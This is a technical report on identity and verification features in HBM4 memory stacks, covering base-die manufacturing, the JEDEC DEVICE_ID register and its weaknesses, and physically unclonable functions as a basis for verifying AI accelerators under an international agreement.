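# Identity and verification features in the base dies of HBM4 memory

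## How an HBM stack is built and who makes its base die

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several memory chips piled on top of one another, wired together vertically and sold as one part, called a stack. The Korean company SK hynix produced the first HBM chip in 2013, and the first products with HBM, graphics processors from the American designer AMD, followed in 2015. HBM is now the usual memory for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. The stacks sit beside the accelerator inside the same package, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung debuts next-gen memory chips for AI systems* (2026) explains, and thousands of tiny vertical wires move data between the layers far faster than conventional memory can.

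Accelerators need this speed because they calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. Ordinary memory chips lie flat, which physically limits the number of data channels, according to Siemens' *HBM3e and HBM4*, a design guide for chip engineers. Without enough bandwidth (the amount of data that memory delivers per second), even the most advanced processors sit idle. Stacking reduces this problem but does not solve it. At Hot Chips 2026, an annual chip conference at Stanford, an engineer at the American memory maker Micron said that accelerators' computing performance grows about threefold every two years, while HBM's transfer speed less than doubles (reported by 민, 2026, in *삼성 ‘연산’ SK ‘패키징’… ‘메모리 장벽’ 넘는다*).

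This dependence gives HBM a possible role in an international agreement on AI. Governments that agreed to limit or monitor AI computing would have to know where the accelerators are. An accelerator may have eight stacks in its package, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together held 90 percent of the market for DRAM, the kind of memory in those stacks, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. If each stack had an identity that inspectors could recognise, they could trace accelerators without relying only on what designers or buyers told them. The natural place for that identity is the base die, the chip at the bottom of the stack. For HBM4, the current generation, two of the three makers have begun to build the base die on a manufacturing process that leaves room for added circuits.

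### What the parts do

A die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer. The upper dies of an HBM stack, called core dies, are DRAM and store the data. The base die beneath them stores no user data and connects them to the processor. Schilling (2026), in *Samsung sieht den Base-Die als wesentliche Weiterentwicklung*, lists power supply, control, testing and the external interface among the functions of a standard base die.

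Through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry signals up and down the stack. A TSV is an electrode that runs vertically through a chip and links the chips above and below, according to CDRinfo. SK hynix says an HBM4 stack has more than 20,000 TSVs, as reported in Hardwareluxx's *SK Hynix konzentriert sich auf Fertigung und Kühlung von HBM* (2026). Tiny metal joints called microbumps connect each die to its neighbour, and a further 16,148 microbumps join the base die to the layer underneath. The stack has a footprint of 12.8 by 11 millimetres and is about 775 micrometres high.

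The layer underneath is the interposer. It is often silicon too, and it carries the wiring between the stacks and the processor, because an ordinary circuit board cannot hold wires fine enough for HBM. The processor is called the host. In the conventional design, it also contains the memory controller, the circuit that issues every read and write, so an outsider can normally reach a stack only through the host. The host receives all its information about the stack through the base die.

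### From wafer to package

SK hynix's HBM4 stacks involve the most companies. Production of the base die starts at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies), while SK hynix makes the core dies in its own DRAM plants and then stacks the dies. In its method, mass reflow with moulded underfill, machines place all the dies on top of one another, a single heating step melts the bumps to join them, and a liquid compound flows into the gaps and hardens. The older alternative bonds the dies one at a time with heat and pressure through a non-conductive film. It handles warped dies better but takes longer. SK hynix now mass-produces stacks with 12 core dies, and customers are testing a 16-die version whose core dies are only about 50 micrometres thick.

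Once the filler has set, the dies form one block. Replacing the base die would require separating thousands of joints in hardened filler without cracking silicon thinner than a hair, so an identity in the base die can reasonably represent the whole stack. The memory maker tests the finished block using circuits in the base die and ships it with a serial number already stored inside. The plant that does this can be far from the DRAM factory. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) describe an HBM assembly and test plant under construction in Singapore, which should add to the company's supply from 2027, while its DRAM fabs are in places such as Taiwan and Japan.

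The stack goes from the memory maker to a packaging plant. Siemens lists TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) and Intel's EMIB as two common packaging techniques. CoWoS in its classic form places the processor and stacks on a shared interposer, while EMIB links them through small embedded bridges. SK hynix and TSMC agreed in 2024 to work on both the base die and CoWoS integration, according to Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC signs MoU with SK Hynix for HMB4 production* (2024). When TSMC does the packaging, it therefore handles the same base die twice, first as part of a bare wafer and later as the bottom of a finished stack. The completed package goes to the accelerator's designer, such as NVIDIA, and then into servers and data centres.

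According to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding to HBM5* (2026), SK hynix's Jaesik Lee said at Hot Chips that the packager grinds both the processor and the memory stacks back to bare silicon before the cold plate goes on. This step also explains the limit on stack height, because a logic wafer is 775 micrometres thick and a taller stack would stick up above the processor. Grinding would presumably remove any number engraved on the top of a stack, so an inspector who has only the finished package needs an identity that can be read electrically.

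### Why HBM4 moved the base die to a logic process

JEDEC, the standards body of the memory industry, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025 under the name JESD270-4. The new interface is 2,048 bits wide, twice the width of HBM3, and each of its data connections carries up to 8 gigabits per second. JEDEC (2025) gives the resulting bandwidth as up to 2 terabytes per second for one stack:

2,048 × 8 Gb/s = 16,384 Gb/s = 2,048 GB/s ≈ 2 TB/s

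The standard also doubles the number of channels (sections of the memory that the host can address independently) from 16 to 32. A stack may have 4, 8, 12 or 16 core dies and hold up to 64 gigabytes. Commercial parts already exceed the standard speed. Samsung (2026) announced a speed of 11.7 gigabits per second for its HBM4, with headroom up to 13. At 13 gigabits per second, a stack delivers 3.3 terabytes per second.

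Sources differ on how compatible HBM4 is with older hardware. JEDEC says existing HBM3 controllers remain compatible, whereas Siemens tells designers to expect new controllers and interface circuits. Both may be partly right if the logic of the commands carries over but the physical connections, which have doubled in number, do not.

The doubled interface meant the base die had to route twice as many data connections. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* calls it close to impossible to do this properly on a DRAM process. That looks too strong, because Micron ships HBM4 without a foundry's help, but the task is still difficult. A process is the sequence of steps that turns blank wafers into circuits, and memory makers have tuned theirs for dense, cheap storage cells. DRAM processes use planar (flat) transistors. Foundries build FinFETs, in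 which the current runs through an upright fin. FinFETs offer better speed, signal integrity and power efficiency, according to the Korean press reports behind TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025).

Reducing power was the pressing reason for making the base die on a logic process. A base die on TSMC's N12, a 12-nanometre-class logic process, runs at 0.8 volts, while its HBM3E predecessor needed 1.1 volts. The energy for switching a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so, everything else equal, the lower voltage would cut that energy to (0.8/1.1)², or about 53 percent of its earlier level. TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025) reports a smaller gain from TSMC's presentation, roughly 1.5 times the efficiency.

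Anyone who wants to add identity circuits will care more about density, since finer logic fits more functions into the same space. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes*, reproduced TSMC's comparison of its two base-die processes. A design on the 5-nanometre process takes up 39 percent of the area it would on the 12-nanometre process and uses 35 percent of the power at the same speed. Shilov added that memory factories were not equipped to make such dies economically, if they could make them at all.

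### Who makes the base die

SK hynix made its own base dies up to HBM3E, the generation before HBM4. In April 2024 it announced a memorandum of understanding with TSMC under which the two companies would first improve the base die's performance (SK hynix, 2024). Data Center Dynamics reported that SK hynix hoped to fit more functions into a limited surface. Two years later, SK hynix exhibited its HBM4 at a TSMC symposium and indicated that the base die is built on TSMC's logic process, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* (2026). TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026) cites the Korean newspaper Chosun Daily as reporting that this is a 12-nanometre process, which is consistent with TSMC's published plans.

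SK hynix's choice of base-die process is less certain for HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4. The Chosun Daily reported that the company was considering TSMC's 3-nanometre process. But according to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC konkretisiert die Fertigung der Base Dies* (2026), TSMC now expects to reach 16 gigabits per second with a base die on N12, and SK hynix (2026) gave the same speed for the HBM4E samples it shipped in June. SK hynix did not name the base-die process when it announced the samples, so it could be either one.

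Samsung's *Decarbonizing Our Value Chain* describes the HBM4 base die as a logic die made on Samsung Foundry's 4-nanometre process. Reports about the base die for HBM4E, the next generation, have been less consistent, but Samsung (2026) confirmed in June that its standard HBM4E uses the same core and base dies as HBM4, including the 4-nanometre base die from its own foundry. The HBM4E stacks passed NVIDIA's qualification tests at the end of September, if the Korean report relayed by Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie* is accurate.

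Micron makes its own HBM4 base die. Its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) describes the base die and the core dies as both "designed and manufactured in-house", although the Tom's Hardware article on TSMC's plans has all three memory makers working with TSMC on HBM4 base dies. TrendForce's sources call the process a DRAM process, and Micron calls it "advanced CMOS", CMOS being the transistor technology of almost all digital chips. The two descriptions are compatible. Shipments of Micron's HBM4 for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform began in March 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). For HBM4E, however, TSMC will make the base die for both the standard and the customised product. A Micron executive repeated this in May 2026 and put the production ramp in 2027, as TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026) reported.

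| Maker | Base die of HBM4 | Base die of standard HBM4E |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, reportedly 12 nm | Process not announced; reports point to TSMC at 12 nm or 3 nm |
| Samsung | Samsung Foundry, 4 nm | Samsung Foundry, 4 nm |
| Micron | Micron itself, "advanced CMOS" | TSMC, production ramp in 2027 |

In late 2026, SK hynix is the only HBM4 supplier whose base dies come from another company's logic factory. An inspector could therefore compare the number of base dies leaving that company with the number of stacks leaving SK hynix. Samsung's base dies also come from a logic factory, but Samsung runs both that factory and the memory plants, so its foundry records are a poor independent check on its memory records. Micron uses no foundry for its HBM4. Stacks of HBM3E and earlier generations, which fill the data centres already built, also have base dies from memory makers' own lines.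 The comparison should become more useful in 2027, when TSMC should be making base dies for two of the three suppliers, and it would be more useful still if Samsung had to buy some from TSMC too.

### Custom base dies

Samsung may have to do so because customers have started to order custom base dies. TSMC offers C-HBM4E, which puts standard HBM4E core dies on a customised base die made on N3P, a 3-nanometre-class process. The mildest customisation, which the chip-design company Rambus has described, keeps the standard interface and adds logic or fast local memory to the base die. A deeper change moves the memory controller from the host into the base die and replaces the wide standard interface with a narrower link between the two chips.

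On 26 August 2026, NVIDIA introduced NVHBM, which puts NVIDIA's own memory controller in the base die. Memory makers will validate and sell NVHBM. According to an unconfirmed Seoul Economic Daily report, relayed by Hardwareluxx's *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden*, NVIDIA insists that TSMC make this base die on a 3-nanometre process, whoever supplies the DRAM. Samsung would then have to order base dies from its direct competitor. With a uniform base die, NVIDIA would not have to qualify three different ones, and a single identity circuit could be used in stacks from all three memory makers. The report includes doubts about whether TSMC can supply enough base dies.

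The makers want to free up area on the processor. Samsung estimates that the memory controller takes up 5 to 10 percent of an accelerator chip and that moving it could raise performance by 10 to 20 percent, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM을 더 똑똑하게” 삼성 vs “더 높게” SK…핫칩스서 격돌*. The change also affects the layout of the base die. Samsung's HBM4 base die measures 11 by 12.8 millimetres, about 141 square millimetres. The standard interface block, called the PHY, occupies more than 8 by 4 millimetres, and the custom link about 8.5 by 1.5, according to figures from the company's Hot Chips talk reported in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026). Replacing the PHY with the custom link frees roughly 19 square millimetres, or 14 percent of the die.

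A verifier could use only part of this area, because the incoming memory controller needs some of it and Samsung would like to put computing circuits there too. A Samsung designer said at the conference that the work began with the question of why a base die on an advanced logic process should not serve as a system-on-chip, a complete small computer on one piece of silicon. Squeezing the interface into less silicon also concentrates its heat, so Samsung proposes a separate cooling path through the stack. Foundry silicon is expensive too, and TrendForce's industry sources estimate that TSMC's base dies make up as much as 20 percent of SK hynix's cost of producing HBM4. An identity circuit that runs only for occasional checks should add little heat, but it would have to compete for area with functions that customers pay for, and the customer has a large say in what goes on a custom die.

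Custom dies are also some way off. Samsung expects to send out custom samples in 2027, and Micron will begin with standard HBM4E and customise afterwards. Amir (2026) points out in *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* that NVIDIA's product has one named customer, which has not said which chip will use it. Samsung also plans a later design called zHBM, in which the DRAM sits directly on the processor. This would remove the interposer between memory and processor, along with any identity feature built into it.

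### What a verifier could want to know

A verifier is an inspector or agency that checks whether a country or company keeps to an agreement. The least demanding identity feature a base die can offer a verifier is an identifier, a stored number that names a device but does not prove that the device is the one named. It needs a few dozen bits of storage, which any of the processes above can provide. An identifier is enough as long as nobody has a motive to cheat, but a cheater can read the number from one stack and make another stack report it.

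Proving that the name is not a copy requires something that a counterfeiter cannot simply write into another chip. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation and so differs from chip to chip. Even the factory that made the chip cannot choose the output or easily produce a second chip with the same one. However, the verifier still receives the answer as data, usually through a host that belongs to the party under inspection. If the answer is always the same, that host can record it once and replay it after the stack has been moved elsewhere.

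Attestation is a signed answer to a challenge that proves which device is answering and, in some designs, what state it is in. The verifier sends a random number that has never been used before, and the chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the silicon. Because each challenge is new, an earlier answer cannot be reused. The base die must therefore contain cryptographic logic and a protected key. The choice of process matters because a 4-nanometre or 12-nanometre logic die has far more room for these circuits than the DRAM-process base dies of HBM3E.

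## Reading the serial number a stack already carries

HBM stacks had a machine-readable identity years before HBM4. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), the HBM2-era standard also known as JESD235A, requires every stack to have an 82-bit DEVICE_ID register that holds the maker, the place and week of manufacture, and a serial number. A verifier who wanted only an identifier would therefore need no new circuits in the base die. It is harder to get the number out of the package and to confirm that it came from the stack.

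### What the register holds

The 82 bits divide into twelve fields.

| Bits | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | Test features | Whether the stack supports the second-generation test functions |
| 80 | Error correction | Whether the stack supports it |
| 79–76 | Density | Memory density, as a code |
| 75–72 | Maker | 0001 Samsung, 0110 SK hynix, 1111 Micron; other codes reserved |
| 71–68 | Manufacturing location | A code that each maker chooses |
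| 67–60 | Manufacturing year | Years since 2011, in binary |
| 59–52 | Manufacturing week | Week number, in binary |
| 51–18 | Serial number | 34 bits |
| 17–16 | Addressing mode | Which of two modes the stack supports |
| 15–8 | Channels | One bit for each of eight channels, showing whether it works |
| 7 | Stack height | 0 for two or four core dies, 1 for eight |
| 6–0 | Part number | Reserved for the maker |

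For example, a stack might have 0110 in the maker field, 00000100 in the year field and 00110100 in the week field. The code 0110 stands for SK hynix. The year field equals 4, and four years after 2011 is 2015. The week field equals 32 + 16 + 4 = 52, so SK hynix made this stack in late December 2015.

The location is harder to decode because each maker assigns its own codes, and an inspector needs the maker's list to read them. JEDEC also does not specify whether the location is the factory that made the DRAM or the plant that stacked the dies.

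The serial number can take 2³⁴, or about 17.2 billion, values. A maker that shipped 100 million stacks a year would need about 172 years to use them up. JEDEC describes the number as a "Unique ID per device", but its definition contains no rule for dividing the numbers among makers. Samsung and Micron could both issue the number 1, and either company could start again from 1 at each plant or in each new year. An official registry of stacks should therefore identify each one by its maker, location, year, week and serial number. These fields total 58 bits.

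JEDEC requires an identity for each channel as well as one for the whole stack, for makers that want to identify the device more finely. In the standard's example of a stack, each core die holds two channels, so the channel identities could in principle distinguish the core dies. But makers may lay out the channels as they like, and the definition does not require each channel to have a different number.

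### Reading it through the test port

The host reads the register through the IEEE 1500 port, a slow serial port for tests and repairs. IEEE 1500 is a general standard for testing blocks of circuitry inside larger chips, and HBM has used it from the beginning, according to *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (Patel, 2024). Nobody can replace a stack once it is inside the package, so a single bad one makes the whole package useless unless engineers can find and repair the fault. The port has seven inputs, which all channels share, and eight outputs, one for each channel.

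To select the register, the host raises a signal that directs the port to its instruction register and shifts in 12 bits. Four of these choose the channel (1111 selects all channels), and the other eight, 00001110, are the code for DEVICE_ID. An update signal puts the instruction into effect. The host then lowers the first signal and sends a capture signal, which makes the stack copy its identity into a shift register, a row of storage cells that move their bits along by one place at every clock tick. The host keeps the shift signal on for 82 ticks and receives one bit per tick. The least significant bit comes first, so the bits arrive in reverse order. For example, week 52, which is 00110100 in the table's order, arrives as 00101100.

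The port's clock has a minimum period of 20 nanoseconds, which gives the time for shifting out the identity:

82 × 20 ns = 1,640 ns = 1.64 microseconds

Loading the instruction takes another 12 ticks, and the update and capture signals take about one each, for a total of roughly 1.9 microseconds. JEDEC allows the host to read DEVICE_ID at any time, including during normal operation, and the memory keeps its contents as long as it is refreshed as usual. An inspector could therefore ask for every serial number in a data centre without interrupting a training run.

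This works only if the host has the circuits to drive the port. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that HBM lacks the built-in controller that runs the test circuits in many chips, so the host must generate every control signal. The article describes a programmable chip whose own test circuits froze these signals whenever engineers tried to test the connections to the memory. The solution was to build a second test controller into the chip. No standard defined how a host should produce the signals, so each designer had to find a method. JEDEC also lets designers run the memory without the port, by holding its reset line low permanently. An inspector would therefore need each accelerator designer's help to reach the register.

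Stacks also have a second test port, called the direct-access port, which does not depend on the host. JEDEC provides it for the memory maker, which decides what its 60 pins do. With the maker's help, an inspector might be able to read the identity through this port without trusting the accelerator. However, the package designer decides whether to bring the pins out of the package. Even when four stacks share some of them, as the standard suggests, the package needs 98 extra pins (20 for each stack and 18 shared). The host can also lock the port until the stack next loses power.

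### Whether HBM3 and HBM4 keep the register

HBM3 keeps the DEVICE_ID instruction. Cadence sells software models of memory that chip designers use to test their memory controllers in simulation, and it lists Device ID among the functions of its HBM3 model. Patel also describes instructions that return a unique device ID and treats HBM3 as the latest generation.

Public documentation confirms that HBM4 has the IEEE 1500 port, but not that it has the DEVICE_ID register. Synopsys' *Architecture and Key Features* describes a competing set of models and lists IEEE 1500 support for HBM2, HBM3 and HBM4. Synopsys also sells the host's half of an HBM4 interface, which supports IEEE 1500 and lane repair, the rerouting of signals around a broken connection. But Synopsys' list for the HBM4 model does not mention DEVICE_ID, and Cadence lists no IEEE 1500 instructions for its own HBM4 model.

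Even so, HBM4 stacks very probably have the register. The instruction was mandatory in 2015 and was still in HBM3, and JEDEC presents HBM4 as an evolutionary step from HBM3. Memory makers also use the number to trace faults, so they have little reason to drop it. The port should last at least another generation, since Synopsys' *Fast-Track Design Verification for AI Accelerators, GPUs & HPC Designs* already includes it in a model of HBM5.

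The register's layout must have changed for HBM4, which has 32 channels and allows four stack heights. The 2015 version has room for only eight channels and a single bit for stack height. If the fields have moved, software that decodes an HBM4 stack with the 2015 table could report the wrong maker or date. An inspector would need the correct table for every HBM generation in the building.

### What drivers and management tools show

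Ordinary software will probably show an accelerator's owner the identity of the board and processor, but not of the memory stacks. The Linux kernel documentation page *Misc AMDGPU driver information* lists what AMD's driver reports. On certain server cards, this includes a product name, a part number and a serial number, all read from a record stored on the board. Newer processors also have a unique ID that stays the same when the card moves to another machine. For memory, the page lists the total amount and the amount in use, but no serial numbers for HBM stacks.

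On some accelerators, AMD's driver also obtains a 4-bit value that identifies the memory's maker. *drm/amdgpu*, a patch by Lazar, added this value to the driver. The driver reads it from a scratch register on the processor, a small storage space that the card's firmware can fill, and not from the stack itself. The driver skips this step when it runs in a virtual machine with a share of the processor, so a cloud customer would not get even the maker's name this way. Another patch, also titled *drm/amdgpu*, set the maker to Samsung for a whole generation of chips. That may well have been correct at the time, but the driver would have reported Samsung even if another company had made the memory.

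In the forum post *Memory Brand/Type*, a user of NVIDIA's Linux driver version 455.45 looked for the memory's maker in several places, including the output of NVIDIA's management tool, nvidia-smi, and did not find it. This is thin evidence about the driver because it comes from one person's search of an old version, and newer tools may show more.

Accelerator designers can probably read the register with their own test tools, because they already need the port for repairs. If so, they could add the serial numbers to the driver's output with a software or firmware update. This would make the identifier unusually easy to adopt in an agreement. The update could also reach accelerators with HBM2 and HBM3 that are already in data centres, whereas changes to the base die could only apply to future stacks.

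### Why a false number looks the same

DEVICE_ID is neither secret nor signed, so anyone who has read it once can replay it. Before the inspector sees it, the host reads it from the port, the firmware stores it, the driver passes it on and a management tool displays it. The party under inspection may control the software at every step.

Suppose an operator secretly sells 100 accelerators in breach of an agreement. Before the sale, it records the serial numbers of their 800 stacks. Without modifying any chips, it then programs an ordinary computer to return these numbers whenever the inspector's software requests them. The numbers match the maker's records and have plausible dates because they came from real stacks.

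Copying a number into another stack is harder. The register is read-only, and no standard instruction changes it. But the maker must write the number at some point, possibly through the direct-access port or one of the 128 instruction codes that JEDEC leaves for makers to define. Someone who knew the maker's method, or who could produce a counterfeit base die, might give a second stack the same identity. The inspector would receive the same 82 bits whether they came from the original stack, the copy or the operator's computer.

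Searching for duplicates would catch only some of these frauds. If two sites report the same number, at least one report is false, but it is impossible to tell which from the number alone. If the operator hides or destroys the original, no duplicate will appear. Inventing a number is riskier for a cheat because the maker has no record of it. But if the maker numbers its stacks in sequence, a cheat who knows one real number can easily guess others close to it.

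When someone permanently reroutes a broken connection, the stack stores the repair, and the host can read it through the port. Differences in these repairs might help to distinguish two stacks with the same serial number. But many stacks may need no such repair, and the host can change the reading by setting a temporary repair over the permanent one. The repair record therefore has the same weakness as the serial number. An inspector who doubts these readings would need attestation instead, with a key that a PUF could help to supply.

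### Recalls, fault tracing and careless diversion

A memory maker that discovers a fault in one week's production can use the location, year and week in DEVICE_ID to pick out the affected stacks. An accelerator designer can trace the memory in a failed package to its batch. ASSET InterTech proposes using the ID code after assembly to check that all the correct dies are present.

Inspectors could use the numbers for a similar stocktake. A site with 10,000 accelerators, each with eight stacks, would report 80,000 identities, which take up only 820 kilobytes. The inspectors could check them against the makers' shipping records for contradictions, such as a stack whose production week is later than the delivery date of its accelerator. This would find bookkeeping errors and some clumsy frauds, but a careful operator could falsify the list without creating contradictions.

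In an agreement, the serial numbers may be most useful against careless diversion, in which a reseller passes accelerators to a forbidden buyer without altering their firmware. The reseller can peel off a label or swap the board, but the stacks and their serial numbers stay inside the package. If one of these accelerators later appears in a seized shipment or at a repair shop, investigators can switch it on and read the stacks' serial numbers with the designer's software. They can then ask the memory maker where it sent those stacks, and ask the accelerator's designer who bought the finished product.

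## Deriving an identity from variation in the silicon

A physically unclonable function (PUF) gives a chip an identity that nobody has to write into it. No two transistors are exactly alike, even when they share a design and sit side by side on a wafer. A PUF turns these differences into a string of bits that is nearly the same each time a chip is read but very different from one chip to another.

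An HBM stack could produce such a string in its base die or in its core dies. In either place, some bits are wrong at each reading, and heat and age increase the number of errors. A PUF's value to an inspector depends on how well the stack can correct these errors and keep the result secret.

### Start-up values in SRAM

SRAM (static random-access memory) is the fast memory inside almost every logic chip. Each cell contains two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The output of each inverter feeds the input of the other, so the pair has two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1. When the power comes on, the cell is in neither state, and the two inverters push it in opposite directions. Their transistors start to conduct at slightly different voltages, and this mismatch usually determines which state the cell enters. A cell with a large mismatch starts in the same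 state nearly every time, but if the two sides are almost equal, electrical noise determines the starting state.

Most cells start up with the same value nearly every time. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, switched 16 microcontrollers (small computers on one chip) on and off for two years, about 11 million times each. At the start of the test, 85.9 percent of the cells gave the same value in 1,000 consecutive start-ups.

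The pattern appears only when the SRAM powers up after losing power completely. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, warn that an ordinary reset often leaves the SRAM powered. The old contents then survive, and the chip cannot recover its pattern. After reading the pattern, the chip should overwrite it so that other software cannot read it.

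### Ring oscillators and arbiters

*Arbiter PUF* (2025) classifies SRAM PUFs as memory-based, as opposed to delay-based PUFs, which compare the speed of circuits. A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters, so its output keeps switching between 0 and 1. Two rings with the same design run at slightly different frequencies, and comparing them gives one bit. Hesselbarth, Wilde and colleagues measured 6,592 ring oscillators 100 times on each of 217 programmable chips and published the data so that others could test PUF designs on many devices. Ring oscillators work whenever the chip has power, which would suit a memory stack that runs for months without a restart.

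An arbiter PUF sends a signal down two paths of nominally equal length and records which copy arrives first. A string of bits called the challenge sets switches that can swap the paths, so each challenge compares a different pair of paths. With 64 switches, there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges.

Engineers call a PUF with so many challenges a strong PUF. A verifier can record a list of challenges and responses at the factory and use each pair only once, so a host can't pass by replaying an old response. This requires no cryptographic logic on the chip. A weak PUF, such as an SRAM or ring-oscillator PUF, has only one response or a few. "Weak" refers to this small number, not poor security. According to *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT* (Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues, 2026), the chip normally keeps the response inside and derives a key from it. That key can then sign any number of fresh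 challenges.

### From a noisy pattern to a fixed key

One wrong bit makes a key useless. A fuzzy extractor is a procedure that turns a noisy pattern into the same key every time. At enrolment, the factory reads the pattern and produces helper data, which lets the chip correct later readings. The factory can then destroy the reference pattern, and the chip can store the helper data without keeping it secret.

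For example, suppose five SRAM cells start as 10110 and the chip has to protect one secret bit, a 1. It repeats the bit five times to get 11111, then compares this with the pattern position by position, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. The result, 01001, is the helper data. When the chip later restarts, one cell comes out wrong and the pattern is 10010. Comparing this with the helper data in the same way gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the secret bit despite the error.

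An attacker who sees the helper data 01001 knows that the pattern was either 10110 or 01001. If both are equally likely, the helper data reveal nothing about the secret bit. But on the microcontrollers that Wang and colleagues measured, 62.7 percent of cells started as 1. At that rate, 10110 would be more likely than 01001 because it has more ones, and the attacker could guess the secret bit correctly about 63 percent of the time. Debiasing schemes can correct for this as long as neither value makes up more than 75 percent of the pattern.

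Real designs use better codes. Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues, in *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs*, propose one that derives a 128-bit key from 992 cells:

1. The chip divides the secret into 22 symbols of 6 bits each, which is slightly more than 128 bits.
2. A Reed-Solomon code adds 9 spare symbols, for a total of 31.
3. A Reed-Muller code turns each 6-bit symbol into 32 bits, which gives 31 × 32 = 992 bits. The chip combines these with the SRAM pattern to make the helper data.
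4. After a restart, the chip finds the most likely symbol for each group of 32 bits. It discards the 5 least certain symbols and can correct up to 2 errors among the others.

In simulations with 12 percent of the bits wrong, this procedure failed about once in a billion attempts. If a site restarted 80,000 stacks, the chance that any would fail to recover its key would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The code guarantees the key's secrecy only if the pattern has enough randomness, because the helper data can reveal up to 992 − 132 = 860 bits of information about the pattern. If the cells had only 64.9 percent of the randomness of ideal bits, as Wang and colleagues measured on their microcontrollers, 992 cells would contain about 644 bits of randomness. That is less than 860, so the mathematical guarantee would no longer hold, although the key might still be hard to guess. A designer would need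 debiasing, more cells or both. Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas (2018) describe the same problem in *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor*: a PUF may have some randomness left after error correction but too little for a 128-bit key.

### Distance within and between devices

Engineers judge a PUF by its fractional Hamming distance, the share of positions in which two patterns differ. The within-device distance, between a new reading and the reference from the same chip, should be close to zero. The between-device distance, between patterns from two different chips, should be close to 50 percent, since two random bit strings agree in about half their positions.

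| Source | Chips | Conditions | Within-device distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 microcontrollers | Room temperature, over two years | Average 2.5%, rising to 3.0% |
| Zeinzinger and colleagues | 28 microcontrollers, 90 nm | 10 to 50 °C | Averages of 3.9% to 7.7% |
| Masoumian and colleagues | NVIDIA chip, TSMC 16 nm FinFET | Up to 85 °C | Maximum 14% |
| Masoumian and colleagues | NXP chip, Samsung 14 nm FinFET | Up to 85 °C | Maximum 10% |
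| Masoumian and colleagues | Xilinx chip, TSMC 7 nm FinFET | Up to 85 °C | Maximum 11% |

The three FinFET results matter most for HBM4 because they come from the same foundries and the same kind of transistor as the new base dies. They look worse than the others partly because they are maximum values. According to Wang and colleagues, error correction can handle up to 25 percent wrong bits, and all three results are within that limit. But Masoumian and colleagues measured only one chip type on each process and gave no between-device distances. Four of the six authors worked for Intrinsic ID, a company that sold SRAM PUFs.

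In Wang and colleagues' microcontrollers, the start-up values of two chips differed in 46.8 percent of bits on average. The figure is below 50 percent because the cells start as 1 more often than as 0. If each cell has a 62.7 percent chance of starting as 1, two independent chips differ in a given position with a probability of 2 × 0.627 × 0.373, or 46.8 percent.

### A worked match with 1,024 bits

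A verifier who only wants to recognise a stack could do without a key. The registry would hold the stack's reference pattern, and the verifier would count how many bits of a new reading differ from it. Suppose the pattern has 1,024 independent bits, an average of 10 percent of them are wrong in a new reading, and the verifier accepts up to 256 differences (25 percent). The right stack should differ in about 102 bits and a wrong one in about 512.

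The Chernoff bound gives an upper limit on the probability of an error:

P ≤ exp(−n · D(t‖p))

Here n is the number of bits, t is the threshold, and p is the probability that any one bit differs. D is the relative entropy, which measures how far the threshold lies from the expected result. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, it is:

D(t‖p) = t ln(t/p) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − p))

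For a wrong stack, p is 0.5 and D(0.25‖0.5) is about 0.131, so the probability of a false match is at most exp(−1,024 × 0.131), or about 10⁻⁵⁸. For the right stack, p is 0.1 and D(0.25‖0.1) is about 0.092, so the probability of a false rejection is about 10⁻⁴¹. A registry of 100 million stacks contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, and the probability that any two stacks match by accident is still below 10⁻⁴².

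These figures assume that the bits are independent. If manufacturing makes neighbouring cells tend to take the same value, the second cell adds little information about the chip's identity. In an extreme case, 1,024 bits could carry no more information than 128 independent ones. The bound on a false match would then rise to about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a search through 100 million stacks could return about five wrong ones. The bound on a false rejection would rise to about 7 × 10⁻⁶, because errors that occur together are more likely to push a reading over the threshold.

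Correlations like these occur in practice. *DUFT* (2026), a study of SRAM PUFs on separate memory chips, found that unstable bits cluster, so an error-correcting code based only on the average error rate of single bits would have been substantially too weak. A memory maker should therefore measure how often whole patterns fail on many stacks, rather than calculate it from single bits.

Bias has a smaller effect. If wrong stacks differ in 46.8 percent of positions, as on Wang and colleagues' microcontrollers, the bound on the probability of a false match rises from 10⁻⁵⁸ to about 10⁻⁴⁵.

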